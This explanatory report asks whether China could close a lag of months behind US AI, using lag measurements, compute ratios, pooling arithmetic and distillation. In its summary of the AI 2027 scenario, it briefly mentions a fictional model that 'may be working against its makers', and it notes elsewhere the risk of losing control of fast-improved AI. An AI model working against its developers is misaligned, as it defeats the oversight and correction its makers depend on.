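# Can authoritarian states close an AI lag faster than democracies, and would democracy survive?

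## How far behind the United States is China in AI, and what does a lag of months mean?

The United States leads China in AI, and researchers usually measure the lead in months. Some people argue that a state with central control over its firms, chips and researchers could quickly close such a short gap. If they are right, democracy's survival may depend on whether democracies can stay ahead.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, argues that the United States and its allies should hold a lead of 12 to 24 months over the Chinese Communist Party, because the company expects AI to make repression far cheaper and to shift the military balance. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips it wants to restrict. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, put the existing lead at six to nine months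 and said that "every month counts", according to *China’s AI runs on American chips*, an explainer from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. China is the case to study because no other authoritarian state has companies building AI models anywhere near the leading edge.

To keep the meanings of "democracy" and "authoritarian state" fixed, this report uses a widely used classification from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which sorts countries into four classes. In a closed autocracy, citizens do not choose their government in multiparty elections. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections, but they are not free and fair. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections, along with freedom of speech and association. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that can restrain the executive. This report calls countries in the first two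 classes authoritarian states and those in the other two democracies. China is a closed autocracy, and the United States is a democracy. The classes are based on elections and rights, so they don't measure how far a government can direct private firms, which democracies have done extensively in wartime.

The frontier is the most capable AI models that exist at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them. Compute is the processing power of AI chips, which laboratories use to train models, run experiments and serve users. A country's lag is the time by which its best models trail another country's, and that same time is the other country's lead.

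### How to measure a lag in months

If China's best model today is about as good as America's best model was last May, China's lag is the time since last May. Deciding what "as good" means is hard, because any single test stops distinguishing between models once they get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

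Epoch calculates the lag afresh for every day. Write $C(t)$ for the best Chinese score on day $t$ and $U(s)$ for the best American score on an earlier day $s$. The lag is

$$L(t) = t - \max\{\,s : U(s) \le C(t) + 1\,\}$$

The lag is the time since the last day on which the best American model scored no higher than China's best model does today. The extra point is there because Epoch treats two models within one point of each other as equal.

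The scores below come from a 2026 edition of the index, which Epoch AI published with its comparison of open and closed models.

| Released | Model | Country | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | United States | 150.00 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | United States | 153.45 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | United States | 157.73 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | China | 151.60 |

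Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, scored higher than the latest models from its Chinese rivals Alibaba and Zhipu. With the one-point allowance, an American model had to score above 152.60 to count as better. GPT-5 fell short of that but Gemini 3 Pro exceeded it, so the last day on which no American model counted as better than Kimi K2.6 was 17 November 2025. The lag on 20 April 2026 was therefore 154 days, or about five months.

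Counting from the last such day rather than the first can shorten the lag by months. Alibaba released a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max on the same day as Kimi K2.6, and it scored 150.16. GPT-5 had scored within a fraction of a point of that more than eight months earlier. The best American score then stayed near 150 until Gemini 3 Pro arrived, so by Epoch's rule Qwen was also only five months behind. Counting from GPT-5 would be equally honest and would give a lag of eight months.

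The scores are also uncertain. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6 a range from 148.44 to 159.28. At the bottom its lag would be over eight months, and at the top it would have beaten GPT-5.4 Pro. The gap is probably much less uncertain than this range implies, because the ranges for the American models extend upwards by a similar amount. That suggests the uncertainty is mostly about the scale and shifts both countries' scores together.

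A lag measured daily also has a sawtooth shape. It grows by one day every day between Chinese releases, even if Chinese laboratories are making excellent progress on unreleased models, and drops at once when a strong model comes out. The lag therefore looks smaller on the day of a big Chinese release than just before the next one.

A month's lag also doesn't correspond to a fixed gap in capability. Epoch found that the best openly downloadable models trailed the frontier in 2026 by an average of eight points, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement, yet Epoch puts the same gap at four months on average. The two figures are consistent because the American frontier barely moved between August and mid-November 2025, then rose by about nine points before the end of April. During such rapid progress, a four-month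 lag amounts to a large gap in capability.

### Current estimates

In Epoch's best-known estimate, China's lag averaged seven months from January 2023 to December 2025, ranging from four months to 14. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was then above average.

Epoch's four-month figure covers a different period, starting in January 2026, and a different group of models. It measures how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail the frontier. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight, while the best American ones are closed, so the open-weight lag is a fair proxy for the Chinese one. The proxy has become less accurate because, as Anthropic notes, Chinese laboratories have started to keep their best models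 to themselves. Chinese developers also released several strong models in early 2026, including two each from Moonshot and Zhipu between late January and late April.

Two governments do their own testing. One is the United States, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The estimated lag depends on which tasks are tested, as CAISI's report on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 shows. Zhipu claimed that its model's coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, and that of Opus 4.8. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but that its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 could therefore be a couple of months behind on coding and about half a year behind overall.

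Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models. The Decoder, a German news site, reports the figure in an article on cyber capabilities, or skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. NDTV identifies the models as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and gives the institute's earlier range as six to ten months for most of 2025. American testers estimated a lag of about eight months for the same DeepSeek model, which is close to the British range given that they used different tests.

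The lowest estimates date from July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the next day, relied mainly on a ranking by the evaluator Arena, in which K3 beat the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. Such a number could come from the index of Artificial Analysis, another evaluator, where K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had come out in June, so by Epoch's rule K3 was weeks behind on that index when it was released.

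Other observers were impressed but did not go that far. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought K3 had cut the gap to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine. But The Decoder reports that K3 trailed the American frontier by a wide margin on cyber skills. CAISI cautions that its cyber score for K3 comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the size of that margin is not well known.

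By the end of November the lag had grown again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch report that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. On the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's newest model scored 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, though a recent change of method accounts for some of the gap. The article also suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as the United States makes it harder for Chinese firms to rent chips abroad and to copy American models. The July figure of a couple of weeks, for K3, was a low point in a lag that repeatedly grows and shrinks, rather than the start of a trend.

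In December 2026 80,000 Hours gave a lag of six and a half months, across dozens of tests. The newsletter ChinaTalk gave six to seven, but noted that every estimate so far dates a model from its release. This is a problem because American laboratories often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while there is some evidence that Chinese laboratories release theirs quickly. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, went only to selected partners in April 2026. ChinaTalk adds two months to correct for this, based on its author's personal estimate, which makes the true lag eight or nine months. Adding time seems right, but the amount is a guess because the laboratories don't publish when their models first worked.

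Some widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage difference in performance scores, not in months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews, reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent. These figures can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the scores were rising at the time. The percentage gap also tends to shrink as tests get too easy, because two models that both get nearly full marks will differ by only a few percent, however far apart they are on harder work.

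Six to seven months is therefore the best estimate of the lag for released models at the end of 2026, and eight or nine months is a reasonable guess for the models inside laboratories. The agreement between sources is a little weaker than it looks because several of them rely on Epoch. ChinaTalk starts from Epoch's average, and Tom's Hardware reports Epoch's findings. But CAISI ran its own tests, and its estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to the estimate for released models.

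### Four kinds of lead

A country can be ahead in more than its models. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, divides the competition into compute, models and applications. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), by Avi Parrack, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, adds research speed and argues that America's lead of a few months in research matters less than its lead of several years in compute. People who disagree about whether China is "catching up" often have different ones of these four in mind.

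The estimates above measure the lead in models, which is a lead in what AI can do today. 80,000 Hours concludes that people should expect whatever worries them about the most powerful American AI to come from China about six months later.

Research speed, or how fast a country's laboratories improve their models, determines whether the lead in models will grow or shrink. With more compute, a laboratory can run more experiments at once and put more AI systems to work on them, but its research speeds up less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research about 1.9 times as fast if both start from equally good models. These estimates fit a square-root rule, under which four times the compute would double the speed.

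If American laboratories advanced 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, as Parrack estimates, the lag would grow by nearly six months every year, because the Chinese would need a year to cover what the Americans cover in a little over six months. Epoch's data show nothing close to that growth between 2023 and 2025. Either the American advantage in speed is smaller or more recent than that estimate suggests, or something else has been helping the Chinese laboratories. ChinaTalk's explanation is that they learn from the Americans ahead of them, mainly by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

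A lead in compute can last longer than a lead in models because chips and data centres take years to build. Compute also limits how much AI a country can put to work. Parrack points out that with nine times the compute, the United States could run something like nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy or armed forces, even if the two countries' models were equally good.

Adoption is how much firms, governments and armies use the models. According to Astral Codex Ten, this is China's best chance, because it already outdoes America in most advanced manufacturing and its government can override objections about lost jobs or copyright. A slightly worse model that runs factories and drones might be worth more than a better one that answers questions in a data centre. Anthropic sees a similar danger, although it ranks model intelligence above adoption. It also lists the sale of AI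 abroad and political stability during the economic upheaval as areas of competition.

The lag in models hardly matters for a lot of everyday work. Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven Chinese and American models to build the same online coffee shop, and most produced a fully working site (published in Spanish as *La IA china acorta distancias*, El Financiero, 2026). The task cost $48.99 with Claude Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. Some American models are cheap too, as OpenAI's budget model did the job for $4.35. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its AI spending from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

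Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have also adopted Chinese models, which they run on local servers. But China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users. Free, downloadable models can spread widely without earning their makers much money to spend on more compute.

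### The compute ratios

Estimates of America's advantage in compute range from 3.5:1 to 50:1. Most of the spread comes from differences in what each figure counts. The table includes two estimates by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, as reported by other sources.

| United States to China | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about 3.5 to 1 | one leading American laboratory against one Chinese counterpart | Parrack |
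| about 9 to 1 | the two countries as a whole, in 2026 | Parrack |
| about 10 to 1 | the two countries as a whole, in 2025 | Astral Codex Ten |
| about 11 to 1 | what America would have against China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions | a study that Anthropic cites |
| about 16 to 1 | the top American laboratories against the Chinese ones, including compute that the Chinese rent abroad | IFP, in ChinaTalk |
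| about 31 to 1 | compute that each country would add during 2026 if nobody smuggled chips | IFP, in Astral Codex Ten |
| about 50 to 1 | AI computing power that each country makes | 80,000 Hours |

The ratios of 9, 10 and 11 to 1 are close enough to treat as one estimate of the national totals, although the 11 is a conditional forecast. The ratios of 31 and 50 to 1 are for new chips, and are higher because China makes few advanced chips and gets much of its compute from American ones that it buys, rents or smuggles. IFP's 31 to 1 falls to 10 to 1 with smuggling at its usual rate, and would fall to about 2 to 1 if Washington allowed the advanced chip sales discussed in 2025. These ratios depend heavily on policy, so one from last year may no longer hold.

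Laboratories are harder to compare than countries. 80,000 Hours presents the 16 to 1 ratio as a comparison of the two countries, but ChinaTalk describes the IFP estimate more exactly, as a comparison of laboratories. Parrack's 3.5 to 1 ratio compares a single pair of laboratories and depends on which Chinese company one picks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so the Chinese laboratory in Parrack's ratio must be much richer than either of them.

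How many months is an advantage in compute worth? IFP looked at how capabilities have grown with compute in the past and concluded that 16 to 1 should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months:

$$\text{lead in months} \approx 3.25 \times \log_2(\text{compute ratio})$$

By this rule, a ratio of 9 to 1 implies a lag of about ten months, and 11 to 1 about eleven. The choice among the three ratios therefore changes the estimate by at most three months. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, and the lower end of that range is close to the rule's result. Either way, the compute advantage implies a longer lag than the six or seven months that evaluators find, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation.

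These ratios also suggest that central control could narrow China's compute gap. If 16 to 1 is right for the laboratories and 9 to 1 for the countries, the top American laboratories hold a larger share of their country's compute than the top Chinese ones hold of theirs. By putting all of the country's AI chips into one project, the Chinese government could therefore reduce the American laboratories' advantage to at most 9 to 1 without making or smuggling any more chips.

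## How could central control close a lead of months?

The Chinese government could order its AI companies to hand their chips, researchers and money to a single project. People who think China will close the gap usually expect its leaders to use this power once they decide AI matters enough.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought the United States was well ahead because its companies had bet far more on AI than anyone in China. He compared China to Google, which looked far behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 but was competing seriously a year and a half later. He expected the Communist Party to make an extraordinary effort once it believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most human mental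 work, was close. Its path to catching up would be to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms".

Central control might make building easier, as well as pooling chips, assigning researchers, giving companies state data and acting without public debate. Stealing algorithms takes good spies, but a government can have those without controlling its companies.

### What a central government could do

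Pooling means giving one project the compute of several laboratories. Barath Harithas, formerly of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* that pooling matters more than how many chips a country has. He projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. But the largest American training runs he considered used about 100,000 chips, so China could match them by gathering a small part of its stock in one place. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) supports his argument, noting that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models.

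But matching one training run is easier than matching a laboratory, which also needs chips for the experiments that lead to its next model. RAND lists the ability to try more approaches as one advantage of America's larger chip stock. Harithas himself expects pooling to stop working in the long run. If a single frontier model needs millions of chips by 2030, as some experts estimate, China would have to devote much of its stock to one model.

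A state could also assign researchers to the project. China has plenty of them. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees there, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay to work. Researchers who now work for rival companies would stop duplicating each other's experiments and could share what they learned.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that talent could make up for a shortage of chips. In its model, AI systems increase the number of researchers a thousandfold, with each as productive as the best people alive, but progress speeds up only 25 times because the researchers have too few chips to test their ideas. The group concludes that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would barely matter. That seems too strong, because if the returns to talent followed a simple power law, the group's own figures would imply that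 a fourfold advantage would nearly double the speed of progress. The real gain would probably be smaller, since the researchers in the model are better as well as more numerous.

Aschenbrenner thinks China's greatest advantage is in building power stations and data centres. He expected electricity to limit the largest AI clusters more than chips would, and a trillion-dollar cluster to need about 100 gigawatts. China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, while American projects could spend a decade in environmental reviews and permitting.

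Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced at the White House in January 2025, gives him some support. According to Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026), the builders of its main site in Abilene, Texas, planned to finish in March 2026 but may not have full power until mid-2027. OpenAI and Oracle also dropped an expansion of nearly a gigawatt after OpenAI's cash-flow forecasts changed. The federal government had endorsed Stargate without underwriting it, whereas a state that pays for its own data centres can keep building when a customer runs short of cash.

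The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, estimates that a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of its electricity price would. But it also found that American projects move faster than those in most other countries, and that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. A country only needs power for the chips it has, so the AI Futures Project expects China's energy advantage to make little difference before 2028, and more in the 2030s if China can make its own chips by then.

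Authoritarian governments collect a great deal of data on their citizens and can give companies access to it through government contracts. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, stressed this mechanism in a 2024 article for Project Syndicate. Zhang cites research by David Yang and co-authors, who found that Chinese AI firms with such contracts tend to be more innovative and commercially successful. The United Arab Emirates has let its firms train models on anonymised hospital records. Firms seeking similar data in Western countries would face many legal obstacles, and Zhang concludes that a democracy could not copy this approach.

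State data probably helps more with facial recognition than with frontier models. Surveillance footage and hospital records contain little that would teach a model to write software or do mathematics. The Emirates still have no company near the frontier, even though, as Zhang notes, they had state data, money, cheap electricity and unrestricted access to advanced chips.

The last mechanism is faster decisions. Lorna Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, describes a "democracy speed gap" in her 2026 article *The 30-Day problem*. In her example, China's government decides on Monday to add a new model to its surveillance system and has it running nationwide by Friday. A democratic government would have to deal with privacy law, procurement rules and legislative oversight, which can take months or years. The Pentagon evidently worries about this too. In January 2026 it ordered that the latest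 AI models be deployed within 30 days of their public release.

Enow's examples are about adoption, but installing models sooner doesn't improve them. Aschenbrenner argues that if AI systems can speed up the development of their successors, a state that takes fewer precautions could improve its models faster than a cautious rival. It would also run a greater risk of losing control of what it built.

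Only pooling existing chips could plausibly close a lag within months. A government could reassign many of them by decree, whereas power stations take years to build. It could assign researchers just as quickly, but they wouldn't be of much use without the pooled chips.

### Chinese centralisation in AI 2027

AI 2027 is the most detailed account of how this might happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. They present it as one possible future, and most of them expected events to take somewhat longer. Its leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent.

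| Date in the scenario | What China does | China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Starts to nationalise AI research. It has 12% of the world's AI compute, and nearly half of that works for a collective led by DeepCent | about six months |
| February 2027 | Steals the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. A secure zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant now holds 40% of China's AI compute | not stated |
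| August 2027 | Has almost all of its compute working for DeepCent, but advances at half of OpenBrain's pace | two months |
| October 2027 | Is still racing OpenBrain, whose new model may be working against its makers | two months |

In the scenario, the theft of a model's weights shortens China's lag more than centralisation does. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. DeepCent gets a model that OpenBrain had only just built, and DeepCent's spies also learn the design of OpenBrain's next one. But even with nearly all of China's compute, DeepCent progresses at half the American pace, so its lag is more likely to grow than to shrink after August.

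The fall in China's lag from six months to two also makes China look closer than it is. By June 2027, OpenBrain's AI researchers have made overall progress about five times faster. The two-month lag in August therefore represents at least ten months of progress at the normal rate, which is a bigger gap in capability than the six-month lag of 2026.

In a separate commentary, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, puts the lag at three to six months through 2028, which is hard to reconcile with the two months in the scenario itself. The group assumes that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent, with little change through 2027. In the scenario, China gathers 10 percent of the world's chips in a single project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent without any help from its government. The group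 accepts that China could catch up, or even take the lead, if it concentrated its chips much better than the United States did. But it thinks its assumptions already favour China, because they have China centralising quickly and almost completely while the United States barely centralises.

### The time it takes to close a lag

A follower closes a lag only by moving faster than the leader. Let $G$ be the lag in months, and let $r$ be the catch-up ratio, which is the follower's speed divided by the leader's. Over the next $T$ months the leader makes $T$ months of progress and the follower makes $rT$. To draw level, the follower has to cover everything the leader covers in that time, plus the $G$ months it was behind at the start:

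$$rT = T + G \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{G}{r-1}$$

If $r$ is 1 or less, the follower never catches up. The table uses $G = 7$, the average lag that ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* takes as its starting point.

| Catch-up ratio $r$ | Months to close a seven-month lag |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 70 |
| 1.5 | 14 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3.3 | 3 |

A short lag can still be slow to close. To close the gap in three months, China would have to advance more than three times as fast as the United States. If American laboratories are holding back their best models and the true lag is nine months, China would have to advance four times as fast.

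China's catch-up ratio has recently been about 1, because its lag at the end of 2026 was close to its average for 2023 to 2025. Centralisation would have to make the Chinese frontier move 50% faster to close the lag in 14 months, or twice as fast to close it in seven.

Some people think China also faces a deadline. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters believe that whoever first automates AI research will pull away from everyone else, even if their lead is small at first. The paper counts Aschenbrenner among these supporters and quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on turning a temporary lead into a durable one. If the doctrine is right, China has to catch up before American laboratories automate their research, and a catch-up ratio that closes the lag in 14 months may be too low.

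### What pooling could do to the catch-up ratio

Parrack's estimates for a leading American laboratory, 3.5 times the compute and 1.9 times the research speed, make it possible to put rough numbers on pooling. If speed grows as a power of compute, the exponent is

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln 1.9}{\ln 3.5} \approx 0.5$$

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose China merged three laboratories of equal size and lost nothing in the merger. The American laboratory's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times, and its speed advantage from 1.9 times to about 1.1 times. If three equal American laboratories then merged too, both advantages would return to their original levels. The last row of the table shows the result if each country put all its compute into one project, using Parrack's national compute ratio of 9 to 1.

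| Arrangement | American advantage in compute | American advantage in research speed | Catch-up ratio from compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mergers | 3.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Three Chinese laboratories merge | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Three American laboratories merge as well | 3.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Both countries pool everything | 9 | about 3 | 0.3 |

On these numbers, the merger would nearly remove the American speed advantage, but China would still be slightly slower, so the lag would never close. China would have to merge about eight such laboratories to reach a catch-up ratio of 1.5 through compute alone, and 14 to reach a ratio of 2.

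The same figures also allow a more favourable reading for China. The first row leaves out what Chinese laboratories gain from copying American work, and those gains have probably kept the actual catch-up ratio near 1. Tripling a laboratory's compute would make it about 1.75 times as fast. If copying stayed just as helpful, the catch-up ratio would rise from 1 to 1.75, and China would close a seven-month lag in a little over nine months.

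This second calculation is the best case for centralisation consistent with the figures, and it is probably too optimistic. A follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so the ratio would fall as the lag shrank. China would gain quickly at first and then more slowly, and might never draw level. Such a merger could plausibly halve the lag, but it would be much less likely to put China ahead.

China may not have enough chips for such a merger. Three laboratories of the size Parrack assumes would together have 86 percent of the compute of a leading American one. By the AI Futures Project's figures, that is 13 to 17 percent of the world's AI compute, and China has about 15 percent in total. So the merger would take nearly every AI chip in China, including those that now serve customers.

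Parrack claims that the United States has room to slow down, and the first objection he names is pooling by China. His national figures suggest an answer that doesn't require the American government to pool anything. Parrack calculates that if China put half of its compute into research, each leading American laboratory could match that amount with a small fraction of its own, and the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI. That ratio assumes that only one American laboratory does the matching. The United States has nine units of compute for each one China has, so it would have 8.5 left and China would have 0.5. If four laboratories each matched China, the ratio would be 14.

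"A small fraction" may be optimistic. If the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent of the world's compute, as the AI Futures Project expects, it would need 38 to 50 percent of its own compute to match half of China's 15 percent. That would be expensive for a company with customers to serve, but it could do it without a merger or an emergency law.

### Could the United States centralise too?

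Democracies have emergency powers over industry, and AI 2027 predicts that Washington will consider using them. In its scenario, the president decides against nationalising OpenBrain in February 2027, after technology executives tell him it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". By August his staff have a plan to take data centres from the trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute would rise from 20 to 50 percent, compared with DeepCent's 10 percent. By the square-root rule, this compute advantage would make OpenBrain's research about 2.2 times as fast as DeepCent's, up from about 1.4 times.

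In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to allow unrestricted military use of its Claude models and threatened, among other consequences, to compel the company under the act, according to the newsletter ExoBrain (2026). Giving a company's data centres to a competitor would be a much bigger step than making it supply its product, and companies would surely fight such a transfer in court. But after the Pentagon's threat, it is hard to argue that only an authoritarian government would try to compel an AI laboratory.

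Some Americans want to go further. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a state-led programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to reach AGI first. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a post from the newsletter Obsolete, replied that the commission's report contained technical errors and repeated the mistake of the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead that did not exist. Such a programme might also provoke the Chinese mobilisation its supporters fear.

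A national project would also have supply-chain problems. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that if the government built one with today's supply chains, Chinese components could end up in its most sensitive data centres, leaving them open to surveillance or sabotage. Bringing those supply chains home would take years, and most of the chips would still come from Taiwan. Private laboratories have these problems too, but a single failure would do much more damage in a pooled project.

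The United States could probably centralise too, but it might take longer to decide. Suppose China merged its laboratories and Washington did the same six months later. With a catch-up ratio of 1.75, China would cut a seven-month lag to two and a half months in those six months. With a ratio of 0.9, it would gain nothing. The delay therefore matters mainly if Chinese laboratories can keep copying as they grow. Once both countries had pooled their resources, the United States would have the larger total and so would progress faster.

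### Has China pooled its laboratories?

There is no public sign of the nationalisation of Chinese AI that AI 2027 placed in mid-2026. 80,000 Hours described Chinese AI in December 2026 as the work of separate companies, both technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece from April 2026, called the industry fiercely competitive and said that Washington was wrong to see it as a single state-run effort. The companies also make money in different ways. Zhipu gets most of its revenue from serving businesses, MiniMax sells access to its models abroad, and Alibaba gives models away to attract customers to its cloud.

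China has some of the institutions and infrastructure for central control. In 2023 the Communist Party set up a Central Science and Technology Commission, and its head, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, also leads a group that approves mergers and directs research money in the chip industry. The government launched the National Unified Computing Power Network in 2022, and CSIS describes it as China's most ambitious attempt to centralise compute. The network is meant to share computing power across the country much as an electrical grid shares electricity. Its target for 2025 was 300 exaflops (300 quintillion calculations per second), about a thirtieth of what Harithas estimated that five American laboratories had at the end of 2024. It also serves many users rather than giving one laboratory first claim on every chip.

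Beijing may not want to pool resources yet. Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as "fast follow": accept a lag in models for about ten years while catching up in chipmaking, and try to win on applications in the meantime. That plan would be sensible unless Beijing thinks AI will soon improve itself and a few months could settle the contest.

Harithas warns that China may hide its AI work, for instance by placing large clusters at industrial sites that already use a lot of electricity, and that the United States might not discover a major advance until a year or two after it happened. A hidden cluster is plausible, but a secret merger of the leading laboratories is much less so, because the companies would have to stop competing for customers or keep up the appearance of competing with far fewer chips and researchers.

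## How much of China's progress depends on following the United States?

Chinese laboratories are closer to the American frontier than their computing power would suggest. The Institute for Progress (IFP) expects a lag of about 13 months from the compute gap alone, but evaluators find one of only six or seven. Much of the difference probably comes from following American laboratories that have already done the work. Following helps less as the gap narrows, so it can keep China near the frontier but can't by itself put China ahead.

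### Why following is cheaper

ChinaTalk calls these gains "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind a leader. Distillation is the best-known example, but a follower would still benefit from being behind without it.

A follower knows what is possible. *The Imitation Trap*, an essay in the newsletter AI Under Heaven, cites a source who thought DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had never appeared. Within months of OpenAI's o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem step by step before answering, several other laboratories had built their own. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's version, R1, took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

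Methods also spread through papers, blog posts, gossip and researchers who change jobs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite having limited information about it.

Waiting also makes training material cheaper. Frontier laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that a model learns from by trial and error. According to ChinaTalk, sellers often offer the same material to more buyers a few months later, at much lower prices.

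Distillation lets a follower skip some of this trial and error. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. A Chinese laboratory can train its own models directly on the resulting models' answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the laboratory can also target particular skills by choosing which questions to ask.

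Finally, a follower can steal secrets or whole models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) also count smuggled chips and the help that Chinese developers get from using American models. Chips are a different kind of help because they add to a country's compute, whereas drafting lets it do more with the compute it has.

### What distillation is worth

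IFP estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months that it expects from a 16 to 1 advantage in compute. 80,000 Hours compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which fits the rule that each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months:

$$13 - 3.25 \times \log_2 4 = 13 - 6.5 = 6.5 \text{ months}$$

IFP had little evidence for calibrating the effect of distillation. Some of it came from experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's outputs. The table gives some of the results that Epoch AI collected. AIME is a mathematics competition for American school pupils, GPQA Diamond is a set of hard science questions, and active parameters are the numbers a model uses to produce each word.

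| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

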